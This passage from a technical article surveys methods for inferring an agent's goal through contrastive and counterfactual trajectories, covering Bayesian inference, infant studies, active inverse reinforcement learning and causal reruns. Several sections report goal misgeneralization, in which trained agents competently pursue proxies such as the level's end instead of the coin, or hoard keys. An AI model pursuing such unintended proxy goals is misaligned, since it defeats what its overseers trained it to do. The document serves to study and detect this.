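# Contrastive and counterfactual trajectories for finding out what goal an agent is pursuing

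## Why a single trajectory does not settle what an agent wants

Goal inference means using an agent's behaviour to work out what it is trying to bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists study how people infer one another's goals, and computer scientists face the same task with trained programs, whose goals nobody wrote down. The task is difficult in every case because one record of behaviour usually fits several goals. In contrastive and counterfactual methods, an investigator gathers more records by changing the surroundings, the instruction or the agent's own state, and compares the agent's behaviour before and after the change.

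Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call inferring a goal from actions an ill-posed problem, because many goals can lead to the same actions. Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand.

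### One run of a coin-collecting agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a much-cited machine learning case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, rewarding it if and only if it collected the coin. In one training episode, the agent starts at the left, runs right, jumps over the obstacles and touches the coin at the far end of the level.

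The trajectory of that run is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did. A rollout is a run in which the agent acts from a chosen starting point, and it yields one trajectory. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A goal is the state of affairs the behaviour is directed at, and a reward function is one formal way to write a goal down. It assigns a number to each state or action, here 1 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else.

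The trainers' reward function correctly rewarded collecting the coin, but the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The two were nearly equivalent during training, but not afterwards. The recorded run fits "collect the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, so both are candidate goals. "Reach the end" is also a proxy goal, meaning one that was correlated with the intended goal in training and that the agent may be pursuing instead.

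According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this kind of failure requires a proxy, another reward that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. The existence of a proxy does not guarantee the failure. Much depends on which reward is easier to learn in training, and the proxy can be easier, for instance because the agent receives it more often.

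### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows exactly what the recorded run is worth. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, apply it to goals. In the terms used here it reads:

P(goal | trajectory) ∝ P(goal) × P(trajectory | goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the trajectory. P(goal) is the prior, its probability beforehand. P(trajectory | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have produced this trajectory. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies prior by likelihood for each candidate goal and then rescales the products to add up to 1.

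Suppose an observer assigns prior probability 0.7 to the goal "collect the coin" and 0.3 to "reach the end", then watches a run of twenty steps. An agent with either goal would take each step with probability 0.9, so the likelihood of the run is 0.9 to the power of 20, about 0.122, under both goals. Multiplying the priors by this likelihood gives 0.085 and 0.036, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3, so the posterior equals the prior. A hundred more runs through levels of the same kind would change nothing, because each run would be equally likely under both goals.

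Suppose now that the coin is halfway along the level and the agent runs past it to the end, which a coin-seeker would do with probability 0.05, through clumsiness, and an end-seeker with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.035 and 0.27, so a single run lowers the probability of "collect the coin" from 0.7 to about 0.11. A situation where two candidate goals predict different behaviour is a distinguishing condition.

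Baker and colleagues take the likelihoods from a model of a nearly rational planner. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected total penalty for getting to the goal after that action, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. This model shows why some goals are hard to separate. Suppose the coin lies three steps before the end wall, on the only route to it, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Whatever the agent does next, the wall is three steps further away than the coin. Changing the goal from the coin to the wall therefore multiplies every available action's score by the same factor, exp(−3β), which cancels when the scores are normalised into probabilities. Until the agent reaches the coin, the model predicts the same behaviour for both goals, for every value of β.

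When the likelihoods are equal, the observer's conclusion comes entirely from the prior, and people don't consider all goals equally likely beforehand. Zhang and colleagues showed participants maps from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes, and asked them, before the player had moved, which of two goals the player had. When only one goal was achievable, participants leaned towards it, though mostly without much confidence. Overall, 61% of the answers favoured an achievable goal.

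A single trajectory can sometimes distinguish between goals if it records timing as well as actions. The same study opens with a guard who watches someone approach a locked door. Walking up to the door fits both "enter the conference room" and "go to the lounge outside it", but a long pause there makes the conference room more likely. Thinking time also differed between goals in the Sokoban maps, where players took an average of 2.84 seconds over the decisive step when their goal was easy and 7.75 seconds when it was harder. Timing was a weaker cue to goals than actions, though, and it helped most where the actions were uninformative.

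### Six ambiguities

Different goals can make the same trajectory equally likely for several reasons, and a test that removes one ambiguity may leave another. Six of these reasons are common enough to need fixed names.

1. Intended goal or correlated proxy: the agent runs right and touches the coin, and it may be after the coin or after the end of the level.
2. Instruction followed or default habit: a robot told to pick up the red cup does so, and it might have picked up that cup whatever anyone told it.
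3. End or means: a cook fetches two eggs, perhaps to restock a shelf, perhaps as a step towards a dish.
4. Different goal, or wrong belief or lack of skill: a visitor walks up to a locked door because she wants the lounge outside, or because she wants the room and thinks the door is open.
5. One motive or several: a courier takes the short road, which saves time and also saves fuel.
6. Rewards that predict the same behaviour everywhere: one reward function is another with every number doubled, and the best policy is the same for both in any environment.

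The proxy can also be a behaviour, such as following another agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. In training it had a partner that always visited them in the correct order, so "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" produced the same trajectories. When the experimenters replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it while steering skilfully around many obstacles.

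The fourth ambiguity is between lack of skill and a different goal, since an agent that misses the coin may want it but be bad at jumping. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, where a policy acts incompetently in a new environment, from goal misgeneralization, where it competently pursues an unintended goal. Its example is an agent that learned to open boxes with keys in levels where boxes outnumbered keys. In levels where keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, even though most of them no longer opened anything. The distinction affects the remedy, because an agent that plans better towards the wrong goal is a worse problem than one that plans badly.

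Scoring an agent on the proxy as well as the intended goal can help show whether it is pursuing the wrong goal or lacks skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in levels where the two goals call for different behavior, with a proxy reward not used in training. The proxy scores followed the same trends as the scores on the true goal, which the paper takes as a sign that the agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. In a game with keys and chests, a proxy reward was hard to define, so the paper counts keys instead. At most three chests were within reach in those levels, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing them.

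Mistaken beliefs need a different treatment, because an observer can't predict what an agent will do from its goal without also assuming what it believes about the world. The visitor at the door may want the room and think it is open, or she may want the lounge and know the room is locked. Both are complete explanations, and each makes her approach likely. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) therefore computes a joint posterior over goals and beliefs. Its program lists every combination of a goal and a possible starting state of the world, weights each by its prior, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each action as it is observed. The model also assumes that the agent knows the true state, which makes the computation tractable but excludes the case where the visitor is wrong.

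Baker and colleagues extend the third ambiguity with a kitchen example. A head chef sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which is a step toward either a frittata or a soufflé. An observer who correctly decides that the eggs are a means still does not know which dish the chef wants to make.

Unlike the other five, the sixth ambiguity cannot be resolved by any amount of behaviour, because it is between reward functions that favour the same actions in every situation. The theory of identifiability covers this limit.

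### Two toys that change places

The simplest remedy comes from research on infants. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes a procedure that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Six- and nine-month-old infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp the same one of two toys until they lost interest. Then the toys changed places, and the hand reached either for the old toy on the new side or for the new toy on the old side.

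Before the two toys swap places, every reach fits both "that toy" and "that side" as the goal. After the swap, the two goals require reaches in opposite directions, so one more reach is enough to tell them apart. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, and those in Woodward's study looked longer when the hand went to the new toy, which indicates that they had taken the original toy to be the goal.

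Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, found the same pattern using an animated fish instead of a hand. Their 24 nine-month-olds looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the fish took the old path to a new goal and 7.30 seconds when it took a new path to the old goal, and 19 of the 24 looked longer at the new goal. The infants' eye movements during the action did not match this pattern. When the fish passed behind a disc on the first test trial, only six of the 24 looked ahead to the side where the old goal now stood. Looking time is therefore an imperfect measure of what an infant expects, though the reasoning behind swapping the goals' positions does not depend on it.

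The first reaches that Woodward's infants saw fitted both goals, so the infants must have used something else to choose between them. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) attributes the choice to a prior expectation, in older infants, that reaches aim at objects. Three-month-olds seem to lack that expectation. After the ambiguous reaches, they looked almost equally long at a reach to a different object (22.00 seconds) and a reach to a different place (22.02 seconds). In a second experiment, the actor reached for the same object in two different places, and infants of the same age then looked longer when he chose a different object (13.21 against 9.52 seconds). When he had instead reached to one place for two different objects, they looked longer at a change of place (13.23 against 7.33 seconds). This is close to what Bayes' rule prescribes,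 because evidence that fitted both goals equally well left the infants' expectations unchanged, while varied evidence shifted them toward the goal it supported.

The test fails when only one toy is present at first. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports from earlier studies that infants looked longer at the new goal when they had first seen two objects, but about equally at the old and new goals when they had first seen one. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* explains that the actor may reach for the toy only because there is nothing else to reach for. This adds a third candidate goal, "any toy". The table shows the likelihood of what the observer sees under each goal, assuming the actor never makes mistakes and chooses at random when the goal is "any toy".

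| Supposed goal | Eight reaches, one toy present | Eight reaches to the same toy, two present | One reach to that toy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| That toy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| That side | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any toy | 1 | 1/256 | 1/2 |

Suppose an agent reaches for a toy, and its goal is equally likely to be "that toy", "any toy" or "that side". If only one toy is present, eight reaches leave the three goals equally probable. If two toys are present, eight reaches for the same one almost rule out "any toy". When the toys then swap places and the agent still reaches for the same toy, this rules out "that side", and the probability of "that toy" ends above 0.99. If the second toy is added only at the test, one reach for the old toy raises the probability of "that toy" to at most two thirds.

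Why infants fail here remains in dispute. On one account, they attribute a goal but cannot tell how the actor would rank a new object against the old one. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, argue instead that infants attribute no goal without a visible choice. Their control group saw an animated block take a needless detour to a lone object, then looked for 5.10 seconds at a new goal and 5.99 seconds at the old one, a difference well within chance. Results from a companion condition with an obstacle in the way count against the ranking account. Robson and Kuhlmeier suggest that infants may register a reach for "an object" without registering which one. On all three accounts, the evidence is incomplete because the actor had no alternative to turn down.

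### Intervention, counterfactual, contrastive pair, perturbation

Swapping the toys is an intervention, meaning a change that the investigator makes to the environment, the instruction or the agent's state while holding the rest fixed. Holding the rest fixed matters because if the investigator had also brought in a new actor, either change could have caused a different reach.

A counterfactual is what an agent would have done in the same episode had one thing been different. For example, would the hand have gone left on the eighth trial if the toys had been swapped? Nobody can observe the answer, because the eighth trial happened only once. The ninth trial, with the toys swapped, is a new episode, and it is a good substitute only to the extent that nothing else relevant changed in between. If the agent is a program, an investigator can often get closer by restoring the saved state and running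 it again with one thing changed.

A contrastive pair is two trajectories, or one trajectory with two instructions, that an investigator compares, using the difference as evidence about the agent's goal. Examples are the reaches before and after the swap, and the runs with the coin at the end and in the middle of the level. The term describes how the investigator uses the records, so both can come from an archive without anyone having intervened.

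A perturbation is a change after which the agent should still pursue the same end, if the supposed goal is the real one. If the coin-seeking agent is pushed back a few steps, for example, it should head for the coin again. Whether a change counts as a perturbation depends on the goal under test. If the supposed goal is to reach that toy, the swap is a perturbation, and the hand should follow the toy across the table. The swap should not affect the hand's movement if the goal is instead to reach that side.

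## Choosing a change that separates the candidate goals

Swapping the two toys separated "that toy" from "that side". Changing the tablecloth would have been just as easy and would have taught the observer nothing, since both goals predict the same reach on any tablecloth. An investigator can often tell a useful change from a useless one on paper, before running the agent again. The procedure has five steps:

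1. List the candidate goals, including likely proxy goals.
2. List the changes that are feasible.
3. For each change, estimate how probable each possible result is under each goal.
4. Make the change on which those estimates differ most, run the agent and update the probabilities of the goals.
5. Choose the next change using the updated probabilities.

The investigator can use the six ambiguities as a checklist when listing candidate goals, and a language model's written reasoning can suggest more. Each candidate must be specific enough to give a probability for every possible result. "The agent wants the coin" is not specific enough until the investigator adds where the agent believes the coin is and how often it makes mistakes. The list therefore needs a separate entry for an agent that wants the coin but looks for it in the wrong place.

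### Expected information gain

Suppose "collect the coin" and "reach the end" are equally likely goals for the coin-collecting agent. The investigator can build new levels in which the agent starts in the middle of a corridor and must first go left or right. In a mirrored level, the coin and the end are both on the left. In a two-ended level, the coin is on the left and there is an end on each side, equally far away. In a split level, the coin is on the left and the only end is on the right.

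| Level | P("left") if the goal is the coin | P("left") if the goal is the end | Expected gain | P(coin) after "left" | P(coin) after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-ended | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Split | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 bits | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Information gain is the reduction in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the negative of the sum of each goal's probability times its base-2 logarithm. It is 1 bit when two goals are equally likely and 0 when one goal is certain. The expected information gain of a change is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result is seen, weighting each possible result by its probability.

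In the split level, "left" and "right" are equally probable overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the coin is 0.475/0.5 = 0.95 after "left" and 0.05 after "right". The remaining entropy is 0.29 bits in both cases, so the gain is 0.71 bits. In the two-ended level, "left" has an overall probability of 0.725 and leaves 0.93 bits of entropy, while "right" has a probability of 0.275 and leaves 0.44 bits. The weighted average is 0.79 bits, so the gain is 0.21 bits. A move to the right would be strong evidence against the coin, but the investigator will probably see a move to the left, which is much weaker evidence.

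With many candidate goals and long trajectories, this sum is too large to do by hand. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it by simulation. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually that of a skilled demonstrator called the expert. The method samples reward functions from the current posterior and simulates trajectories for each one, assuming a nearly rational expert. For each simulated trajectory, it divides the probability under the reward function that produced it by the average probability under all the sampled reward functions. The average logarithm of that ratio estimates the expected information gain.

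One of their experiments shows why an investigator should not just choose the situation where behaviour is hardest to predict. In a six-by-six grid, the program had to learn how bad mud, water and lava were by choosing the squares where the expert would start. One corner was a "jail" that the expert could never leave. No move there is better than another, so the model expert picks at random. An earlier selection rule, which favoured unpredictable moves, chose the jail every time, so the program learned nothing. Expected information gain avoids the jail because the moves there are equally random under every reward function. The equivalent in the corridor would be a level where the agent goes left with probability 0.50 under both goals, which gives a gain of 0 bits.

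An investigator who can run only one more test and needs a useful result may not want to rely on the average gain. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback with the largest worst-case gain instead. The two-ended level looks even weaker by that standard, because a move to the left would remove only 0.07 bits of uncertainty, compared with the average of 0.21.

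### Worst-case distinctiveness

Expected information gain compares changes by how much a run would reveal about the agent's goal, whereas researchers in goal recognition design, a branch of automated planning, compare them by how soon a run would reveal the goal. Their usual measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear, which Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced in 2014. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) defines it for two goals as the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that belongs to an optimal plan for each. For a whole environment, it is the highest value over all pairs of goals.

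Their example is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts at S and is heading for one of the top corners, G1 or G2.

```
G1  .   .   .   G2
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   S   .   .
```

Reaching either corner takes six moves, four upwards and two sideways. An agent that goes up first can make four moves that fit both goals before it has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If the designer removes only the move from S to the square above it, the agent must go left or right at once, and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. The shortest path to each corner is still six moves.

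The measure describes a worst case, so an agent in the open grid could still reveal its goal immediately by stepping left first. A designer who wants to protect the agent's privacy has to prevent that too. Pozanco and colleagues remove four moves, so that the agent must take four steps before anyone can tell which corner is its goal.

A value of 0 guarantees an early answer only if the agent takes a shortest path, and people often don't. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, recruited 200 people to play navigation games on six-by-six grids. Predictions that assumed a shortest path were correct for 71% of the moves of players held back for testing, while those of a neural network trained on other players' moves were correct for 84%. The researchers then used the network's predictions to decide which squares to block or unblock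 in 30 new grids, and tested these grids against other versions with another 200 people. In the grids designed around the network, players with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a Bayesian program inferred their goals most accurately from partial paths. This is a reason for an investigator studying a trained agent to base predictions on the agent's past moves.

### Environment design for inverse reinforcement learning

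In goal recognition design, the possible goals are usually a few marked squares. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments for the harder case where any square might carry a reward or a penalty. They pick the next environment T by solving

max over T of min over π of E[V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

Here π is a policy and R is a reward function drawn from the current posterior. V\*(R, T) is the highest total reward any policy could earn in environment T if R were the true reward function, and V(π, R, T) is what π would earn. The difference is the regret of π, and E averages it over the posterior. The inner step finds the policy with the lowest average regret in each environment, and the outer step selects the environment where that minimum is largest.

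The corridor levels show how the regret rule differs from information gain. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the agent has time to visit only one side. In the split level, any compromise policy has an expected loss of 0.5, because the side it visits satisfies only one goal. In the mirrored and two-ended levels, going left satisfies both goals, so the regret is 0. The regret rule therefore assigns no value to the two-ended level, although a run there provides 0.21 bits of information. This makes sense for an engineer who wants a robot to perform well whichever goal is the true one. Information gain is more useful to an investigator who wants to know the goal itself, because the regret rule can't rank the available environments once each has some policy that satisfies all the remaining candidates.

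The algorithm repeatedly samples reward functions from the posterior, finds the environment with the highest regret, records the expert there, and updates the posterior using the trajectories from all environments so far. For tasks too large for an exact posterior, a second version infers a separate reward function from each environment's trajectories and another from all of them together. It then selects the environment where the joint estimate performs worst when judged by the separate estimates.

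Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the method in a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava. The program could add or move obstacles, and it received two expert trajectories per maze. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so its trajectories gave no evidence of the other two. Random obstacles did little better, since the expert often went to the same goal or had no way through. With mazes chosen for high regret, the program located all three goals after three rounds.

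The advantage was less consistent in simulated movement tasks. The researchers gave each method 50 expert trajectories, trained new policies on the inferred reward functions and scored those policies in environments that the expert trajectories did not cover. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One fixed environment |
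|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing environments worked better than using a single fixed one in all four tasks, but it clearly beat using random environments only in the maze and Swimmer. On Hopper and HalfCheetah it did slightly worse than random, though within the margin of error, so the benefit there came from varying the environment, with no measurable gain from careful selection.

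### Newer active methods

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) also uses information gain, and helps to explain when selecting environments is useful. For each available environment, the program calculates how much the expert's best behaviour would change if different aspects of the reward function changed slightly. It then selects the environment where this behaviour is most sensitive to the aspects that earlier demonstrations left most uncertain. In a set of 100 random mazes, this rule reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

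How much selection helped depended on the set of environments. It gave no advantage when all of them revealed the same facts about the reward. When they differed to about the same degree, the program sampled them almost evenly. Selection helped most when the set was uneven. After 100 demonstrations from such a set, the worst shortfall across 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 for the new rule, 0.165 for the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn.

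The program often chose mazes that nobody could solve because every goal was walled off. In these mazes the simulated expert wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that they were all worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded unsolvable mazes as uninformative. The difference comes from how the expert is modeled. A person in an impossible maze might stop moving, so an investigator should check how the agent behaves when its options are equally good before relying on such a test.

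Some tasks have stages, such as patrolling four rooms in a fixed order, so the right action depends on what the agent has already done. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes a method that starts by listing the task structures that fit the behaviour seen so far. The method then searches for two histories that end in the same place, where half the candidates imply that the agent has reached the same stage after both and the other half imply different stages. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the stages must differ, which eliminates the candidates that implied the same stage. Identical actions eliminate no candidates, because two stages can call for the same move.

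In the patrol task, 1,152 candidates fitted the initial data. In 96.6% of trials, active selection reduced them to the 36 correct ones, which differed only in how they named the stages and rooms. Randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates. Five perfect halvings would be enough to cut 1,152 candidates to 36, but the program was allowed up to 250 queries each time it lengthened the histories.

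### When the true goal is not on the list

All these calculations divide probability among the goals the investigator considered, and Bayes' rule makes those probabilities sum to 1 even if every goal is wrong. Suppose the agent in the split level stands still, which a coin-seeker might do with probability 0.002 and an end-seeker with probability 0.001. The posterior for the coin rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although neither goal explains this behavior well.

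A partial remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis that spreads its predictions widely. Suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 0.10, the coin and the end have priors of 0.45 each, and "none of these" assigns a probability of one third each to going left, going right and standing still. If the agent stands still, the posterior for "none of these" rises to 0.96, which is a sign that the investigator should think of more goals. The exact figure means little, because both the prior and the one-third predictions are guesses.

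This remedy fails when an unlisted goal predicts the same behaviour as a listed one. The agent might go left because it is drawn to anything yellow, and the coin is yellow. After a move to the left, "none of these" falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and the coin looks well supported. To catch such a case, the investigator has to make exploratory changes to features that no listed goal mentions, such as painting the coin blue. Repainting doesn't change the behaviour expected under either listed goal, the coin or the end, so the expected gain between them is no greater than before, and a strict ranking would never favour the repainted level. The investigator therefore has to set aside some runs for such changes.

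The warm-up phase in Villin and colleagues' method, which goes through every environment in turn before selection begins, has a similar effect. The method did better without it, but the true reward in those experiments was always in the family of rewards being considered, so the result doesn't show that exploration is useless when the investigator's list of candidate goals may be incomplete.

Replacing the list with a broad family of reward functions also helps. In a second experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave every square of a seven-by-seven grid its own unknown reward, which covers many goals that nobody would have listed. But a fixed reward for each square cannot express "visit room A, then room B", because the value of entering B depends on whether the agent has been to A. Shehab and colleagues' method covers such tasks, but the investigator must set an upper limit on the number of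 stages.

An investigator who knows the intended goal doesn't always need a list of rival goals. The training method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes no prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of the levels that expose it. It concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score on the intended goal, and a proxy can cause such a shortfall even if nobody has identified it. A large shortfall shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the goal the agent is pursuing, and lack of skill can also cause one. The method requires a reward signal that favours the intended goal in levels that expose the proxy, and access to such levels before deployment. If the coin sits at the end of every level the trainers can build, the proxy of reaching the end never lowers the agent's score.

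## Running the agent again in an altered environment

Once an investigator has chosen a change, they must make it while keeping everything else the same. This is easier with a program than with a person, who remembers the previous trial and loses interest. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, bases a method on controlled changes like this. It shows that observation alone cannot answer six questions an analyst might ask about a trained agent.

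### Seed, branch and intervention

The method needs a simulator that runs the agent and its environment together. The investigator then takes four steps:

1. Fix the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events. With the same seed and the same starting state, the run comes out the same every time.
2. Run the agent to the point of interest and save the full state of the environment and the agent, including anything the agent has in memory.
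3. Branch the run by restoring the saved state and letting the agent continue from there.
4. In one branch, set a single variable to a chosen value, then compare that branch with an unaltered one.

If the two branches differ, the change caused the difference. One pair of branches describes one episode, so an investigator who wants a probability, such as how often the agent turns left, has to repeat the comparison with many seeds. A shared seed gives both branches the same chance events only while they draw their random numbers in the same order. If moving a coin makes the simulator draw one extra number, every later chance event in that branch changes. Giving each source of chance its own seed avoids most of this problem.

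Causal inference has a notation for the fourth step. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among runs where X happened to be x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when the investigator sets X to x. The two can differ when something else influences both X and Y. The DeepMind experiments on gated rooms, memory and generalisation use the same causal tools, but why the difference matters is easiest to see in a small maze.

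### The grass-and-sand maze

The agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A reward pill lies at the end of one arm, and the episode stops when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is grass or sand. In ordinary levels, the type of floor indicates which side the pill is on, so an agent can succeed by looking for either the pill or the type of floor.

The researchers compared two trained agents, A and B. Both reached the pill in over 98% of ordinary runs, and an observer could not tell from those runs which cue either agent used. The researchers then placed the pill independently of the floor.

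| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P(goes left), pill set on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| P(goes right), pill set on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Change in P(goes left) when the pill moves from right to left | 0.009 | 0.992 |

The last row follows from the two above it. Agent A went right in 47.3% of runs with the pill on the right, so it went left in the other 52.7%. With the pill on the left, it went left in 53.6% of runs, which means the pill's position had almost no effect on A's choice.

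Agent A found the pill almost always in ordinary runs, whereas a guessing agent would have found it only half the time. Something that normally accompanies the pill must therefore have been guiding A. When the researchers set the floor themselves, A's choice followed the floor, and A reached the pill about half the time because the floor pointed the right way about half the time.

An investigator who has old runs but cannot move the pill can sometimes calculate the same probability with the adjustment formula:

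P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f)

T is the end the agent reaches, R is the side of the pill and F is the floor. The sum runs over the two floors, grass and sand. P(T = left | R = left, F = f) is how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is f. P(F = f) is how common that floor is across all levels, wherever the pill lies, and it does the correcting. Simple observation uses a different weight:

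P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f | R = left)

P(F = f | R = left) is the fraction of levels with the pill on the left that have floor f. Suppose an agent chooses its direction from the floor alone. With the pill on the left, it goes left with probability 1 on the floor that usually accompanies a left-hand pill, and with probability 0 on the other. If this pairing always holds in ordinary levels, the observational weights are 1 and 0, and the result is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, the same as for a perfect pill-seeker. There are no data for the second product, since that maze never occurs. If the two floors are equally common overall, the adjustment formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

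The formula therefore needs at least some runs with the unusual floor. If the archive has none, somebody has to build that maze. The formula also corrects only for the variables in the sum. If the lighting also varied with the pill, an investigator working from old runs would have to think to include it. The main advantage of a rerun over a calculation is that the investigator can place the pill at random, which breaks its link with the floor, the lighting and every other feature, including those nobody has thought of.

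### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the original experiments with the coin-collecting agent, which played a simple arcade game called CoinRun. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, then put the coin in random accessible places. The agents still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin.

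When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. The researchers counted deaths and getting stuck separately, as failures of capability.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin can lie in its path. The researchers estimated how often by treating the coin as invisible. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it less often than estimated. The coin evidently still had some influence on their behavior, so "reach the end" describes their goal only approximately.

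"Reach the end" is also ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. However, the critic, the part of the trained program that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An investigator who inferred the goal from the critic would have chosen "go to the wall", which the agent's behaviour contradicts.

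In a maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. Colour and shape always occurred together in training, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer either. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This showed that the agent had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

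These were small networks that learned one game each, several years ago, and their failure rates say little about today's systems.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

Moving the coin also makes the level unfamiliar, so an agent that misses the coin may only lack the skill to reach it. Failure at the intended goal is evidence of a different goal only if the agent competently reaches something else.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* formalises this condition by comparing two explanations of a trajectory. One is an agent heading for some square of a grid, averaged over all the squares that could be its goal. The other is a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. The researchers generated artificial walks on a 20-by-20 grid to imitate different failures. The formula gave walks that went straight to the goal's old position after the goal had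 moved a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave 0.0674 to walks that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route. The method worked on these clean examples, but the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

DeepMind (2022) gives a related definition of agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. An experimenter could therefore also change what the actions do, for example by swapping the controls for left and right. But an agent could fail to adapt simply because it had no chance to learn the new controls.

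*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a more practical check, based on two kinds of level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, C. Because one such policy is enough, an agent pursuing the proxy may still achieve the intended goal in a distinguishing level. For example, if walls cut the mouse off from the corner, every policy scores zero on "go to the corner", so all of them are equally good for that proxy. Some of those policies reach the cheese and some don't, so a corner-seeking mouse could do either.

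The researchers built both kinds of level on 13-by-13 grids, placing a wall on each square with 25% probability. A mouse started on one of the free squares.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese on a random free square | Reaching the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently | Reaching the dish |
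| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Average number of keys carried |

These recipes are approximate. Random walls sometimes cut off the cheese, so no mouse can reach it, whatever its goal. The study therefore uses the performance of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the realistic maximum, rather than a perfect score.

With standard training, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and keys environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, 1% was enough for all the regret-based training methods. These figures and the 2% from CoinRun don't establish a general threshold for the share of altered levels needed.

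The proxy return, meaning the mouse's score on the proxy goal, helps to show whether a low score on distinguishing levels comes from lost skill. The study adds a second check, performance on ordinary levels, which shows whether the mouse ever learned the task. The combinations read as follows:

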